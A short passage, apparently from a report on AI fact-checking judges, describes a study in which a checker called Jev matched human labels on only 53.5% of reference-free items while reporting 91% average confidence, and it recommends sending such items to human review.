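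For some kinds of item, no confidence threshold helps. Li and colleagues also had Jev check 200 general responses for false statements without a reference text. Jev agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them, with an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). A threshold of 90% would accept many of these verdicts. Users can easily see which items lack a reference text, and could send them all to human review whatever confidence Jev reports.
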